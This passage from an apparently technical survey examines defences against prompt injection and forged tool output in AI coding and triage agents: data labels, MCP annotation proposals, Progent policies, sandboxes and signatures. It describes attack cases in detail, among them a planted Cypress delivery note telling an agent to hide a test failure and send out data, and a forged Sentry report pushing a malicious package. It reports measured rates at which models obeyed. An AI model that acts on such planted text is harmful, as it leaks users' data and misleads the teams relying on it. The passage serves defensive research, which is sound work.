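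Many of the tasks that FIDES failed were tasks it was supposed to block. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. Reading the file lowers the context's label, and the code then blocks the payment. Fixing a fault based on a log is much the same kind of task.

### Labels on tools

Someone must label every field before a system like FIDES can use it. In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, Ntousakis (2026) argues that this is too hard at scale and labels whole tools instead. Ntousakis's system, SAMOS, places a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers. A developer or administrator declares whether each tool reads confidential data and whether it writes to confidential places. The gateway keeps a running label for the session and checks every call against it.

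Ntousakis tested SAMOS against a known attack on GitHub's MCP server. A stranger opens an issue in a public project, asking the agent to collect information from all the owner's projects and add it to a public page. When the agent reads the issue, the gateway marks the session as public. When the agent then tries to open a private project, the gateway blocks it. The same rule would presumably stop an owner who wanted the agent to compare a public bug report with private code.

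The case study also showed that a fixed label doesn't suit every tool. GitHub's server uses the same tool to read files from public and private projects. Ntousakis suggests either splitting the tool in two or having it return a label with each file, which would mean labelling data rather than tools. The thesis reports no success rates. SAMOS's labels also cover secrecy but not trust, so a command forged to look like a maintainer's would pass its checks if it touched no private data.

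A tool's label can be accurate without indicating what the tool will return. In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets a page offer tools to a visiting agent. In their design, the browser gives each tool a trust label when a script on the page registers it. They then made 80 attack attempts with malicious instructions in the tool's description and 80 with the instructions in the content it returned.

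| Defence | Instructions in the description | Instructions in returned content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 succeeded | 42 succeeded |
| Labels only | 71 | 38 |
| Code that strips out text | 25 | 2 |
| A second model that inspects text | 0 | 2 |

Labels alone made almost no difference. They did little for returned content because the browser fixes the label at registration, before the content exists. With descriptions, the attacker's script ran on the same page as the site's own scripts and received an equally valid credential, so the browser had no grounds for marking the script's tool as untrusted. Lee and colleagues did not have the browser block anything, so they tested how labels affect an agent's judgement, not strict enforcement. But a strict policy would also have allowed these calls, because the labels were favourable.

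The third row offers some support for FIDES's approach. There, code replaced the returned content with placeholders, much as FIDES replaces it with variables, and nearly all the attacks failed.

Lee and colleagues also showed why a label has to follow the data. In another test, a tool on one page returned instructions to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to a second page. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 80 percent of runs. When the browser removed the tool as the agent left the first page, the attack still succeeded in 70 percent, because the tool's text remained in the conversation. It never succeeded against the full system, which also cancels the trust label on text that a removed tool left behind.

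### What MCP can express

Most agents get their data through MCP, so its handling of labels matters more than that of any single research system. Since March 2025, MCP has had tool annotations, which include four yes-or-no hints in a tool's description: whether the tool only reads, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with the outside world. The last hint, `openWorldHint`, is the closest to a source label, because a client (the agent's side of the connection) could use it to treat a tool's output as possible outside text. If a server omits the hints, the client should assume the riskier answer for each. In practice, many servers omit them, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

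In March 2026, Model Context Protocol's maintainers reviewed five open proposals for further labels, known by their SEP numbers (Specification Enhancement Proposals).

| Proposal | Status in March 2026 | Later status |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913, trust and sensitivity annotations | Draft | Still a draft in April |
| SEP-1984, annotations for governance and user experience | Draft | Still a draft in April |
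| SEP-1561, `unsafeOutputHint` | Proposal | Not on the April agenda |
| SEP-1560, `secretHint` | Proposal | Not on the April agenda |
| SEP-1487, `trustedHint` | Proposal | Not on the April agenda |

The April entries come from Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a group to discuss such proposals. A draft has a maintainer as its sponsor. The other three apparently had no sponsor and may no longer be open, because the project closes a proposal as dormant if it has no sponsor within 180 days.

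None of the five was among the 36 accepted or final proposals in Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* in May. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in the July version, contains no new trust label either. The August roadmap does not include trust labels in the work planned for the following six to twelve months, and proposals outside its priorities face a longer wait and a higher bar. Under the roadmap, the protocol may even drop an older set of content annotations, for audience and priority, because most developers have not adopted them.

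SEP-1913 would matter most for forged program output. It would label what a tool returns, whereas the existing hints describe only the tool. Engineers at GitHub and OpenAI wrote it after running into gaps in MCP in their own products. According to the commit message that introduced it, which appears in Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, a server could mark a result as sensitive, private, from the outside world or possibly malicious, and could state its source. Each item in a mixed set of search results could have its own label.

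The proposal also includes rules for combining labels, which Model Context Protocol (2026) summarizes. Within a session, sensitivity can rise but never fall, a warning on any piece of data applies to the whole, and the list of sources only grows. These rules are the same as Denning's and Biba's joins.

### Honest servers and dishonest ones

The chief objection to all such annotations is that the server writes them. A malicious server can label a tool read-only even though the tool deletes files. When the first hints were under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server. The specification defines all annotations as hints, which clients are to distrust unless they trust the server. The maintainers add that an annotation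 enforces nothing, and that anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs).

One reply to this objection is that many servers are trustworthy. A company that runs its own MCP servers behind a login can base policy on their annotations. For example, once a tool has returned outside text, a client could treat the whole session as tainted and require approval for any later risky actions.

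This reply is strong for forged program output, because the forgery usually comes from someone other than the server's operator. Sentry, for example, had no reason to hide which parts of a forged report a stranger wrote, but MCP had no standard way to mark them. An accurate label would have given the client grounds to block the command the report recommended, and the stranger could not have removed the label, because it would not have been part of the event.

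GitHub has begun to label tool results without waiting for the standard. The documentation for *ifc* (pkg.go.dev, 2026), a component of GitHub's MCP server, defines labels that mark each result as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. A separate service enforces them. Clients that don't support the labels will ignore them, so for now they protect only users whose software includes that service or a similar one.

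*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes using similar labels earlier in the process, to decide what an agent reads. At the setting "approved", the agent sees only content from people with an explicit relationship to the project. This would keep Passerby42's comment from reaching the model, but it would also block a useful bug report from a stranger.

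### One label for a whole result

GitHub's labels also have a common weakness: one label can cover data from different sources. A change to its issue search, proposed by the developer gokhanarkan, always labels the entire result as untrusted because users write issues. This is safe, but it means that the account names and roles GitHub supplies are trusted no more than the body of a comment.

If the error event had a single label, its arrival time would be untrusted along with its message. FIDES would then hide both, and the agent could not search for changes around 02:14 without first lowering its context's label. SEP-1913's labels for separate items would only partly solve this. They could give two comments different labels, but each comment's author and body would still share one.

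FIDES can label a whole result, a single field or anything in between. Costa and colleagues added the labels with wrappers, short pieces of code around each tool, so a company could do the same for the services it uses most without waiting for MCP. Someone who knows GitHub's format can write a wrapper that labels the author field as trusted and the body as untrusted. But someone has to write a wrapper for every tool and update it whenever the service changes its format. This approach also rarely works for tools that return plain text without fields.

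### When everything becomes untrusted

The other weakness follows from the join, which can lower trust but never restore it. Suppose a share $p$ of all tool results contains some outside text, and an agent puts $n$ results into its context. If the results are independent of one another, the chance that the context is still trusted is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 30 percent and the agent reads ten results, this is under 3 percent. An agent investigating a fault may read that many in the first few minutes. From then on, every consequential action needs the developer's approval, which carries the same risk of careless approvals as an overly strict CaMeL policy.

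Hiding text in variables delays the lowering of the context's label, but one unnecessary step can still lower it. In one of the Slack tasks, the model requested a list of all channels although the user had already named the one it needed, and the list lowered the label. Costa and colleagues suggest giving the model information about labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning.

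Another way is to work out which parts of the context influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method that looks for a smaller set of messages that yields a similar answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. If the set contains no untrusted messages, the answer can keep a more trusted label. This is safe because the model generates the new answer without seeing the discarded messages. The method cannot help when the answer depends on the log.

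FIDES can also track how much information an answer could contain, ranking yes-or-no answers lowest, then choices from a list, then free text. A policy may allow a yes or no from an untrusted source but not free text. The version that Costa and colleagues tested did not include the restricted formats. Even with these formats, one false answer could trigger a harmful action.

Finally, a developer might raise a label after checking a log extract, or a program might raise one after scanning a document for injected instructions. Costa and colleagues warn that relying on such scanners can weaken the guarantee. Forged data is a particular danger because it may contain no instruction for the scanner to find, in which case the program would label it as trusted.

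An agent could also start a new session, whose empty context would be trusted again. Ntousakis proposes something similar for secrecy, using a second agent in a separate session. The new session is trusted only because it contains nothing from the log, so any finding the first agent passes to it must keep its label.

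## The case for limiting what a deceived agent can do

Some forgeries will get past every defence described so far. Training cannot teach an agent to recognise a word-for-word forgery, and a developer can still approve a harmful command that code has correctly labelled as untrusted. Supporters of containment therefore assume that attackers will sometimes deceive an agent, and they use ordinary code to limit what a deceived agent can do.

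### Why some deception looks unavoidable

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model.

OpenAI trains its models to resist prompt injection, yet it shares much of this view. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an email that the company's automated attacker devised. When the user asked the browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent on such attacks, but considers prompt injection, like scams, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

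OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks con artists play on people, so a filter has to detect lies, often without the context it needs. Customer-service workers also sometimes believe false stories, so company software caps the refunds they can give. ChatGPT has a similar limit. When code detects that the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, it asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

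Governments give similar advice. On 1 May, CISA (2026), a US cyber security agency, announced guidance it had written with five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), the Australian agency's copy, lists prompt injection among the weaknesses that agents inherit from language models. The agencies advise putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, as quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals. The NCSC itself says an agent isn't ready for use if its owner cannot understand, monitor or contain it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, the NCSC urged companies to use sandboxes and tightly controlled access, according to the magazine's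 *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

Models have become harder to fool and may continue to improve. But *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, still records successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this view into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

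- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" recommends that an agent have no more than two of these abilities in a single session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An attacker who wants to steal private data needs the agent to have all three. If a task requires them all, Meta calls for human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check.

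An agent that repairs Sentry errors normally has all three. Its owner could remove any one of them, at a price.

| Property removed | What the agent would do instead | What the owner would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Read only reports from the company's own test machines | Crashes that only customers see |
| Sensitive access | Work on a copy with no passwords or customer data | Faults that appear only on the live system |
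| Changes and outside communication | Propose a repair for a developer to apply | The developer's time |

In Meta's own example, a fast internal coding agent keeps its access to production systems but does not process untrusted input. Software filters everything the agent reads according to who wrote it.

David C relays a simpler rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it reads. After reading passerby42's comment, the agent could do only what passerby42 can do, which doesn't include running commands on the developer's computer. The rule works like Biba's low-water mark, but it lowers permissions instead of labels.

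### Credentials and sandboxes

One way to apply such rules is to give the agent very little to misuse. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends a token for each task, which the agent's software exchanges for short-lived credentials. Each credential covers a particular resource and action and stays out of the model's context. For the failed backup, the first credential might only allow the agent to read last night's log, and the agent would need another to restart the service.

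An agent can sometimes do more than its credentials suggest. Willison describes a case at Cline, which makes a coding agent, where an automated process that sorted bug reports shared a cache (a store of reusable files) with the process that published new releases. A prompt injection in a bug report could therefore plant files in the cache that could steal the publishing secrets when the nightly release loaded them. Cline was slow to act on a warning about the flaw, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered version. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that the possible damage depends on what an agent can actually do, and that a warning in its prompt doesn't remove any of those abilities.

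A sandbox limits the damage from code the agent runs. The vendor blog mayagentic quotes documentation on how two coding agents restrict network access. OpenAI's Codex blocks internet access by default while the agent works, and a developer who turns it on has to choose which sites to allow. Claude Code's sandbox sends its traffic through an outside proxy that permits only the domains listed for that project.

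With no network access, the command in Tenet's forged Sentry report could not have downloaded its package. Many projects need npm, though, so a developer might add it to the list of allowed servers. The package would then run and could damage any file in the sandbox, but it could not send stolen passwords to a server that wasn't on the list.

### How Progent checks tool calls

A sandbox can't tell a useful email from a harmful one if the agent may send email. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a policy. In outline, a policy for the failed backup might be:

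```
forbid  delete_file   when the path is in /archive
allow   delete_file   when the path is in /tmp
allow   read_log      when the service is "backup"
```

Code applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. By default, the agent receives an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so it can try something else.

A fixed policy would have the same trouble with debugging as a fixed plan. Progent therefore has a language model write the first policy from the user's request, before any outside text arrives, and propose changes as the agent learns more. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

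$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

so the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for a call that $P'$ allows and $P$ does not. If it finds one, the change is an expansion and needs approval.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The list calls for a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service.

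| What arrives | Proposed change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's list | Allow reading recent emails and posting to Slack | Expansion, needs approval |
| The user's Slack name | Allow Slack messages only to that name | Narrowing, automatic |
| An email with a planted instruction | Allow sending the inbox to a stranger | Expansion, needs approval |

Even if the planted instruction fools the model that proposes changes, it cannot silently give the agent a new power, though an approver can still make a mistake. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that people make errors when writing them.

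An attacker can exploit the second row with forged data. Before the Slack name arrives, the policy also allows messages to other people. If an attacker forged the name, the solver would correctly classify the change as a narrowing, and the agent could then send the summary only to the attacker. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only the powers the task needs and attacks on the text an agent writes. Within that scope, Progent stopped nearly all the attacks in their tests.

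### The Cypress test

In November 2026, Mikhalev measured how well such limits work when a model nearly always obeys the attacker (*Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, 2026). Mikhalev built a demonstration agent that reads the results of failed tests and posts a summary. The tests run in Cypress, a tool that checks whether a website behaves as it should.

The website was a small page of orders that was supposed to trim each customer's delivery note to 40 characters. One note was 407 characters long, and the trimming test failed. Cypress printed the expected text and the text it found, so its 620-character error message included the customer's whole note. The agent then read that message as part of its prompt.

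The note began as an ordinary delivery instruction and then addressed the AI assistant. It described the failure as a known "flake", a test that fails now and then for no good reason, and asked the assistant to leave it out of the summary. It also asked the assistant to:

- send the full details of the failure to an outside address;
- call a screenshot tool and a shell tool, which runs commands;
- open the summary with an alert to everyone in the chat channel and a link containing data from the test run.

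Mikhalev tried three open models over 55 runs between 8 and 29 November. One acted on the note in 156 of 165 triages, or 95 percent. The other two did so in 12 and 9 triages, although they copied the note into nearly every summary.

The restrictions stopped every attempt. The agent could read the test run only through one controlled interface and could post only once, through a separate program called the notifier. It held no credentials for Cypress, Slack or Kubernetes, which manages the programs on the cluster. It also couldn't start work on its own, because each triage required a signed notice of a failed run.

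Mikhalev rejected filtering as an alternative, because a strict filter would remove the error details that the agent needs.

Mikhalev designed both the restrictions and the attack, and used a single note, so the result doesn't show how well the system would withstand an attacker who had studied it for weaknesses. But in this test, the protection didn't depend on the model. One model obeyed the note at least 13 times as often as either of the others, yet the attacker gained no more from it than from them.

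An earlier test shows what a deceived agent can still do under such limits. *Prompt Injection Evals* (Mikhalev, 2026) tested six small open models on office tasks, using a cluster without internet access. Some of the reports the models read contained planted instructions.

| Model | Planted instructions obeyed | Attempts to email outsiders | Unrequested emails to colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-1B | 6 of 12 | 0 | 17 |
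| Granite-4.1-3B | 3 of 12 | 0 | 14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 of 12 | 0 | 9 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 1 of 12 | 0 | 7 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 1 of 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0 of 12 | 18 | 0 |

No email reached an outsider, and no model deleted a record. Granite-4.0-1B never tried to email an outsider because the software running it would accept only company addresses. When Mikhalev hid that requirement from the model, it tried 37 times, and the tool server refused every attempt.

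All 18 of the attempts that the limits blocked from Qwen3.5-2B came from doing what its users had asked, such as sending a report to the board at a holding company. The limits also let 47 unrequested emails reach colleagues, because the rules allowed any address inside the company.

### The powers a repair agent needs

An agent that only writes summaries is easy to restrict, but a repair agent has to run commands, change code and restart services, and those powers make a forgery dangerous. If the policy lets the agent install packages because some repairs require it, an attacker can recommend a malicious package in a forged report.

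A false conclusion can also do harm when the agent takes no forbidden action. In the Cypress test, a summary that left out the failed test could have led the team to release broken software. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answer. Promptfoo's *Agent Over-Trigger Containment* describes how an attacker can plant a log entry that names a healthy machine. A security agent that can disconnect machines from the network may then disconnect that one and cause an outage if it doesn't look for trusted evidence first.

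Supporters of containment can reply that most of the work in a repair is finding the fault. Kiro, which makes a coding agent, reports that 96.9 percent of its incident-triage agent's tool calls only read information, and that a company can put checks on the rest. The figure doesn't measure harm, and the remaining 3.1 percent of calls presumably include the most dangerous ones. But it suggests that a company could check those calls closely without slowing most of the work.

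The agent can also prepare a repair without being able to apply it. In OpenAI's example, a coding agent may run approved tests and propose a change, but it cannot merge or deploy the change. OpenAI admits that a deceived agent may still waste time or propose something harmful. Someone then has to review the change itself, because approval prompts have failed when they relied on the agent's description.

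The owner can keep a way to undo changes that an agent makes by itself. Jarmak describes an incident in which the same failure could affect both a database and its recovery data. If an agent can delete old backups to free disk space, the owner should therefore keep at least one copy that the agent cannot access.

### Checking a fact by a second route

None of these limits corrects a false belief. To correct one, the agent or its software has to check the claim against a source the forger cannot write to.

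For the forged bug comment, code could require the agent to supply the ID of the comment that recommended the fix, then fetch that comment from GitHub and read its author by fixed rules. If the agent supplied the ID of the comment it had really read, the code would find that passerby42 wrote it. If the forgery included the ID of a maintainer's real comment and the agent supplied that instead, the code would find that the comment didn't contain the command.

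This wouldn't work for a forged Sentry report, because Sentry has stored the forgery and would return it again. Here the agent could try to reproduce the crash in a sandbox. Suppose developers can reproduce 60 percent of genuine crashes, while 1 percent of invented reports happen to describe a real one. By Bayes' rule, a successful reproduction divides the odds of forgery by

$$\frac{0.60}{0.01} = 60$$

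A failed attempt to reproduce a crash multiplies the odds that the report is forged by only 0.99/0.40, or about 2.5, because many genuine crashes are also hard to reproduce. A successful attempt confirms only that the fault is real. An attacker who finds a real bug can report it accurately and recommend a malicious package as the fix, so the agent should work out the repair from the code.

Some developers already build such checks into their agents. An open-source triage tool by chrisleekr records whether the agent tried to reproduce a bug and whether it succeeded. The agent fills in this record itself, so a deceived agent could get it wrong. Having code run the test and record the result would be safer. The software company LaunchDarkly has one agent investigate an alert and another recheck the evidence. The second agent adds protection if it consults different records, but it will probably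 repeat the first agent's mistake if it rereads the same forged log.

Code can copy the list of failed tests into the summary directly from Cypress, regardless of what the model writes. Mikhalev's notifier appears to work this way, since the file explaining its design is named "the notifier writes the facts". Where no second source exists, the agent can describe the claims in the report and leave the repair to a developer.

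## Does proof of origin show that content is genuine?

When an agent has no second record to check a report against, a valid signature can look like the next best evidence. What it is worth depends on what the agent needs to know. An agent that acts on an error report may be relying on any of four separate claims:

1. The monitoring service sent the report, and nobody has altered it since.
2. The customer's program produced the report.
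3. The program wrote the text itself and did not copy it from a visitor.
4. The report justifies the proposed action.

Each claim can be true when the ones below it are false. Sentry can deliver, unaltered, a report that no customer's program produced. A program can produce a report containing a stranger's words, as Cypress did when its error message included a customer's whole delivery note. And a backup program can itself write an accurate "disk full" message that gives an agent no good reason to delete the archive.

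### The forged Sentry event

If Sentry signed every event it sent to an agent, the fake event that Tenet's researchers submitted with a public DSN would also get a valid signature, because Sentry did receive, store and send it.

| Claim | Forged event | What could support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry sent it unaltered | True | Sentry's signature |
| The customer's program produced it | False | A signature made with a key that only the program has |
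| The program wrote the text | False | A reliable record of which text came from outside |
| It justifies running the command | False | Evidence about the fault and about the command |

Bayes' rule gives the value of a signature in general. Let $q$ be the share of forgers who can get a valid signature on their text. If every genuine report has a valid signature, then finding one changes the odds of forgery as follows:

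$$\text{odds after} = q \times \text{odds before}$$

If only one forger in a thousand can get a signature, a valid signature divides the odds of forgery by a thousand. But Sentry would sign events from anyone who had copied the DSN from a website, so $q$ would be 1 and the odds would stay the same. Sentry's signature would still not let the agent verify whether an event came from a real crash, which was Tenet's complaint, as quoted by Muncaster.

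The customer's program could sign the report instead, but it runs in the visitor's browser, where a signing key would be as public as the DSN. Scrambling the code would only slow down a visitor looking for the key. Even if the key stayed hidden, the visitor could make the page's own code sign an invented error.

A Sentry DSN can include a secret key beside the public one. In a forum thread, *Sentry Public DSN using Raven Java client*, a respondent advised a developer to use the secret version in a desktop application. Anyone with a copy of the application could have extracted the key, but the respondent accepted this risk because a thief could only send events in the developer's name. Sentry now calls the secret key "effectively deprecated" and plans to ignore it.

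Sentry can also reject events from unapproved websites by checking the Origin header, which browsers set correctly but an attacker's script can set to anything. When a developer pointed this out in *Client-side logging and security*, the reply was that Sentry could not realistically prevent it and that any key in a client-side application carries the same risk. *How does Sentry prevent spammers?* compares the DSN to the credentials inside Twitter's official app, which people could extract and use to pass off their own software as the app.

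### Reports from a company's own servers

Signing would help more with crashes on a company's own servers, which can keep a key that visitors never receive. Sentry already advises customers to use separate projects, with separate DSNs, for browser and server code. A company could also have the server sign each report. The agent's software would verify the signature after fetching the report from Sentry, and would permit repairs based only on verified reports. The agent could still read browser reports and describe them to a developer.

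A stranger with the public DSN could then no longer get an agent to run a command by reporting a fake server crash. For this to work, the company would have to put the signed text in a field that Sentry stores unchanged.

This would establish that the server produced the report, but the server may have copied part of the text from a visitor. Suppose it fails to read a delivery date and reports:

```
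event:   date-parse-failed
input:   (whatever the visitor typed)
```

If the server signs both fields with their names, the agent's software can rely on the server's label to know that the second field came from outside. Many programs instead put the input in the middle of a sentence, often one generated by a library whose code the programmer has never read. The server would then sign the visitor's words as part of its own message. Anyone who could trigger the error could get their text signed, and $q$ would be back to 1 for the claim that the program wrote the text.

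### Requirements that an attacker changes before signing

In *Signed but Not Safe*, their experiment with signed lists of a user's requirements, Chen and colleagues also measured how much the signature itself adds. A coordinating model writes the list, two workers make proposals based on it, and a final model combines these into a decision. If a request for access to a computer system limits access above level 2 to seven days, for example, the list would include this rule:

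$$\text{level} > 2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{days} \le 7$$

Code signs the list, verifies the signature when the list arrives, and checks the final decision against every rule. If the decision breaks a rule, the final model gets one chance to correct it. If the correction fails, the system does not act.

Chen and colleagues compared this with an unsigned list that code also checked, and with an ordinary JSON list that nothing checked. They counted a decision as unsafe if it broke one of the user's original requirements and the system went ahead with it anyway. The table gives the results for 48 tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

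| Attack | JSON list, no check | Unsigned list, checked | Signed list, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Requirement rewritten on its way to the other agents | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0% |
| False tool result given to a worker | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| False tool result given to the final model | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Hostile line added before signing | 79.2% | 41.7% | 37.5% |

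Averaged over the rewriting attack and the two false tool results, the rate of unsafe decisions fell from 69.4 percent with the JSON list to 9.0 percent with the signed list. With the unsigned list it was about 35 percent, so somewhat more than half of the improvement came from having code check the decision. The rest came from signing, which helped only by stopping the rewriting attack. Without a signature, the code enforced the attacker's version of the requirement.

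The system mostly became safer by refusing to act. Without an attack, it decided correctly in 43.8 percent of runs with either the signed list or the JSON list. When the attacker rewrote a requirement, the system with the signed list refused to act in 97.9 percent of runs and completed no tasks correctly, so an attacker could still block decisions without being able to change them.

The attack in the last row corrupted the list before the code signed it, and led gemma-4-12b to an unsafe decision 97.2 percent of the time. The hostile line withdrew a requirement, rewrote it or was an instruction to omit it. Code also confirmed that every item on the list quoted the request, but this could not expose the hostile line, which was already part of the request. The small difference between the signed and unsigned lists in this row cannot come from the signature, since both systems started from the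 same corrupted list.

A forged Sentry event with a signature from Sentry would fail for the same reason: the attacker's text was there first.

Of the checks that Chen and colleagues added before signing, the most useful one looks in the user's text for words of obligation, such as "must" or "only", and refuses to sign if the list doesn't cover the sentences that contain them. All 76 of the unsafe decisions that the hostile line had caused across three models failed this completeness check. The price in refused requests and lost work varied by model:

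| Model | Ordinary requests refused | Correct decisions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 43.8% → 35.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% → 61.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 22.2% | 77.8% → 77.8% |

With Qwen3-8B, the checks refused 22 ordinary requests, but only four of those refusals prevented a correct decision. Of the other 18 requests, seven would have led to unsafe decisions and 11 would have produced no decision anyway. The benefit of the checks is probably also smaller than it looks, because Chen and colleagues took some of the words that the checks search for from the attack templates and did not test an attacker who reworded the hostile line to avoid them.

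### The confused deputy

Leong found a similar limit in tests of an agent that could delete files in a sandbox. The agent's software used a MAC to check every stored record before the model could read it. The October 2026 version of the paper reports 750 trials, split equally among records that had a MAC made with the wrong key, had altered content, were too old, reused a nonce or had no MAC. The software refused all 750 records.

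As with the signed log record, the software checks the MAC, the age and the nonce by fixed rules, so correctly written code had to refuse every one of these records, and it did so before calling any model. The number of trials therefore does not show how the system would fare against a cleverer attacker. Such tests can still find programming mistakes. In a separate set of tests, Leong found that a record dated 600 seconds in the future would pass the age check, because the code calculated its age as minus 600 and checked only that the age was not too high. Leong fixed the mistake, which only someone with the signing key could have exploited.

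In other trials, a trusted tool supplied a validly signed record containing a request to delete files. The software correctly accepted the record, but it also required a token for every deletion. In some trials, it already held a token that permitted deletions in a single temporary folder.

The token limited deletions to the folder. The agent tried 83 times to delete something outside it, and the software blocked every attempt. In 34 of these attempts, the agent used a link that sat inside the folder but led elsewhere, and a simpler check of the path's text would have allowed them. But inside the folder, the agent deleted files for the attacker nearly as often as for the owner. It carried out the deletion in 31 of 42 trials (74 percent) when the attacker's record requested it, and in 80 percent of trials when the owner had approved it. Many of the failures in both groups came from a limit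 on the length of Claude Sonnet 5's replies. With a higher limit, the rates rose to 86 percent for the attacker's requests and 96 percent for the owner's.

This makes the agent a confused deputy. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 after an incident with a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. A user asked it to save debugging output to a file in that directory that held billing records. The user didn't have permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. Checking the compiler's identity would not have helped, because the compiler really did write to the file.

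The coding agent in the Sentry attack is in the compiler's position because it has the developer's permissions and the stranger who wrote the error report has none. Hardy's solution was to make the user supply permission to write to a file along with the file's name, so that the compiler could not use its own permission by mistake. Under the same rule, the agent could not run the stranger's command, because a stranger's error report could never come with permission to run commands on the developer's computer. To enforce this rule, the agent's software has to track that the command came from the stranger's text. It can get this from a source label on that text, but not from Sentry's signature on the whole event.

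Leong also found that signing stored records did not protect against forged instructions that arrived as tool results, because the check covered only stored records. A company would have to apply the check to every source the model reads.

### Signed tools and packages that do harm

A signature on a program identifies its publisher and rules out later changes, but the publisher may have put something harmful in the program. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built signed tools that did their advertised job while secretly leaking data. One reads text from scanned documents by sending them to an outside service. Suppose an agent uses this tool on a salary sheet and then on an invoice, and the company allows the service to see only the invoice. The tool keeps the salary sheet in memory and adds it to the invoice request, so the sheet leaks even though the tool's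 signature is valid and the destination is allowed.

Every malicious version passed the signature check and did its advertised job. The researchers made 153 attack runs against several sets of defences:

| Defence | Runs in which data leaked |
|---|---|
| Signature and pinned publisher key | 114 |
| The same, with labels on the tool's replies | 108 |
| Also limiting the files and destinations the tool can use | 51 |
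| Also restarting the tool for every call | 15 |
| Separate copies of the tool for different destinations | 0 |

The last row is Aun and colleagues' own system, which gives each copy of a tool only the data that its destination may see and discards the copies after every call. The hidden code still runs, but it has nothing to leak. Because the same team wrote the system and most of the attacks, the zero in that row needs independent testing. The result in the first row does not, because a signature covers the hidden code along with the rest of the program, so there is no reason to expect it to stop a leak.

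These tests covered leaks, not forged results. But a tool with hidden code could just as easily return an invented log, and a signature on the tool, or one the tool added to the log, would still be valid.

Attackers have already exploited this gap. On 11 May 2026, they released 84 malicious package versions under the name of TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries on npm. The packages had valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements of the repository and build process a package came from. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the attackers used a pull request to plant code in a cache that TanStack's release process later loaded, much as in the attack on Cline. The code stole a temporary login token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish the packages. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and release process.

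SLSA is a framework that grades how well a build process protects the packages it makes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* quotes the security company StepSecurity, which said that the attestations met SLSA's Level 3 but confirm which process made a package, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended". The SLSA project disputes the grade. Level 3 requires a platform to keep builds from affecting one another, and the project argues that this would have blocked the attack. Both agree that the signatures were valid.

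A rule that accepts any valid attestation would be even weaker for an agent that installs packages. The attacker behind a forged error report could publish a harmful package from their own repository with a fully accurate attestation. The agent's software should at least check that the package comes from the expected repository, although the malicious TanStack packages would have passed that check too.

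### Fewer forgers, and a way to trace them

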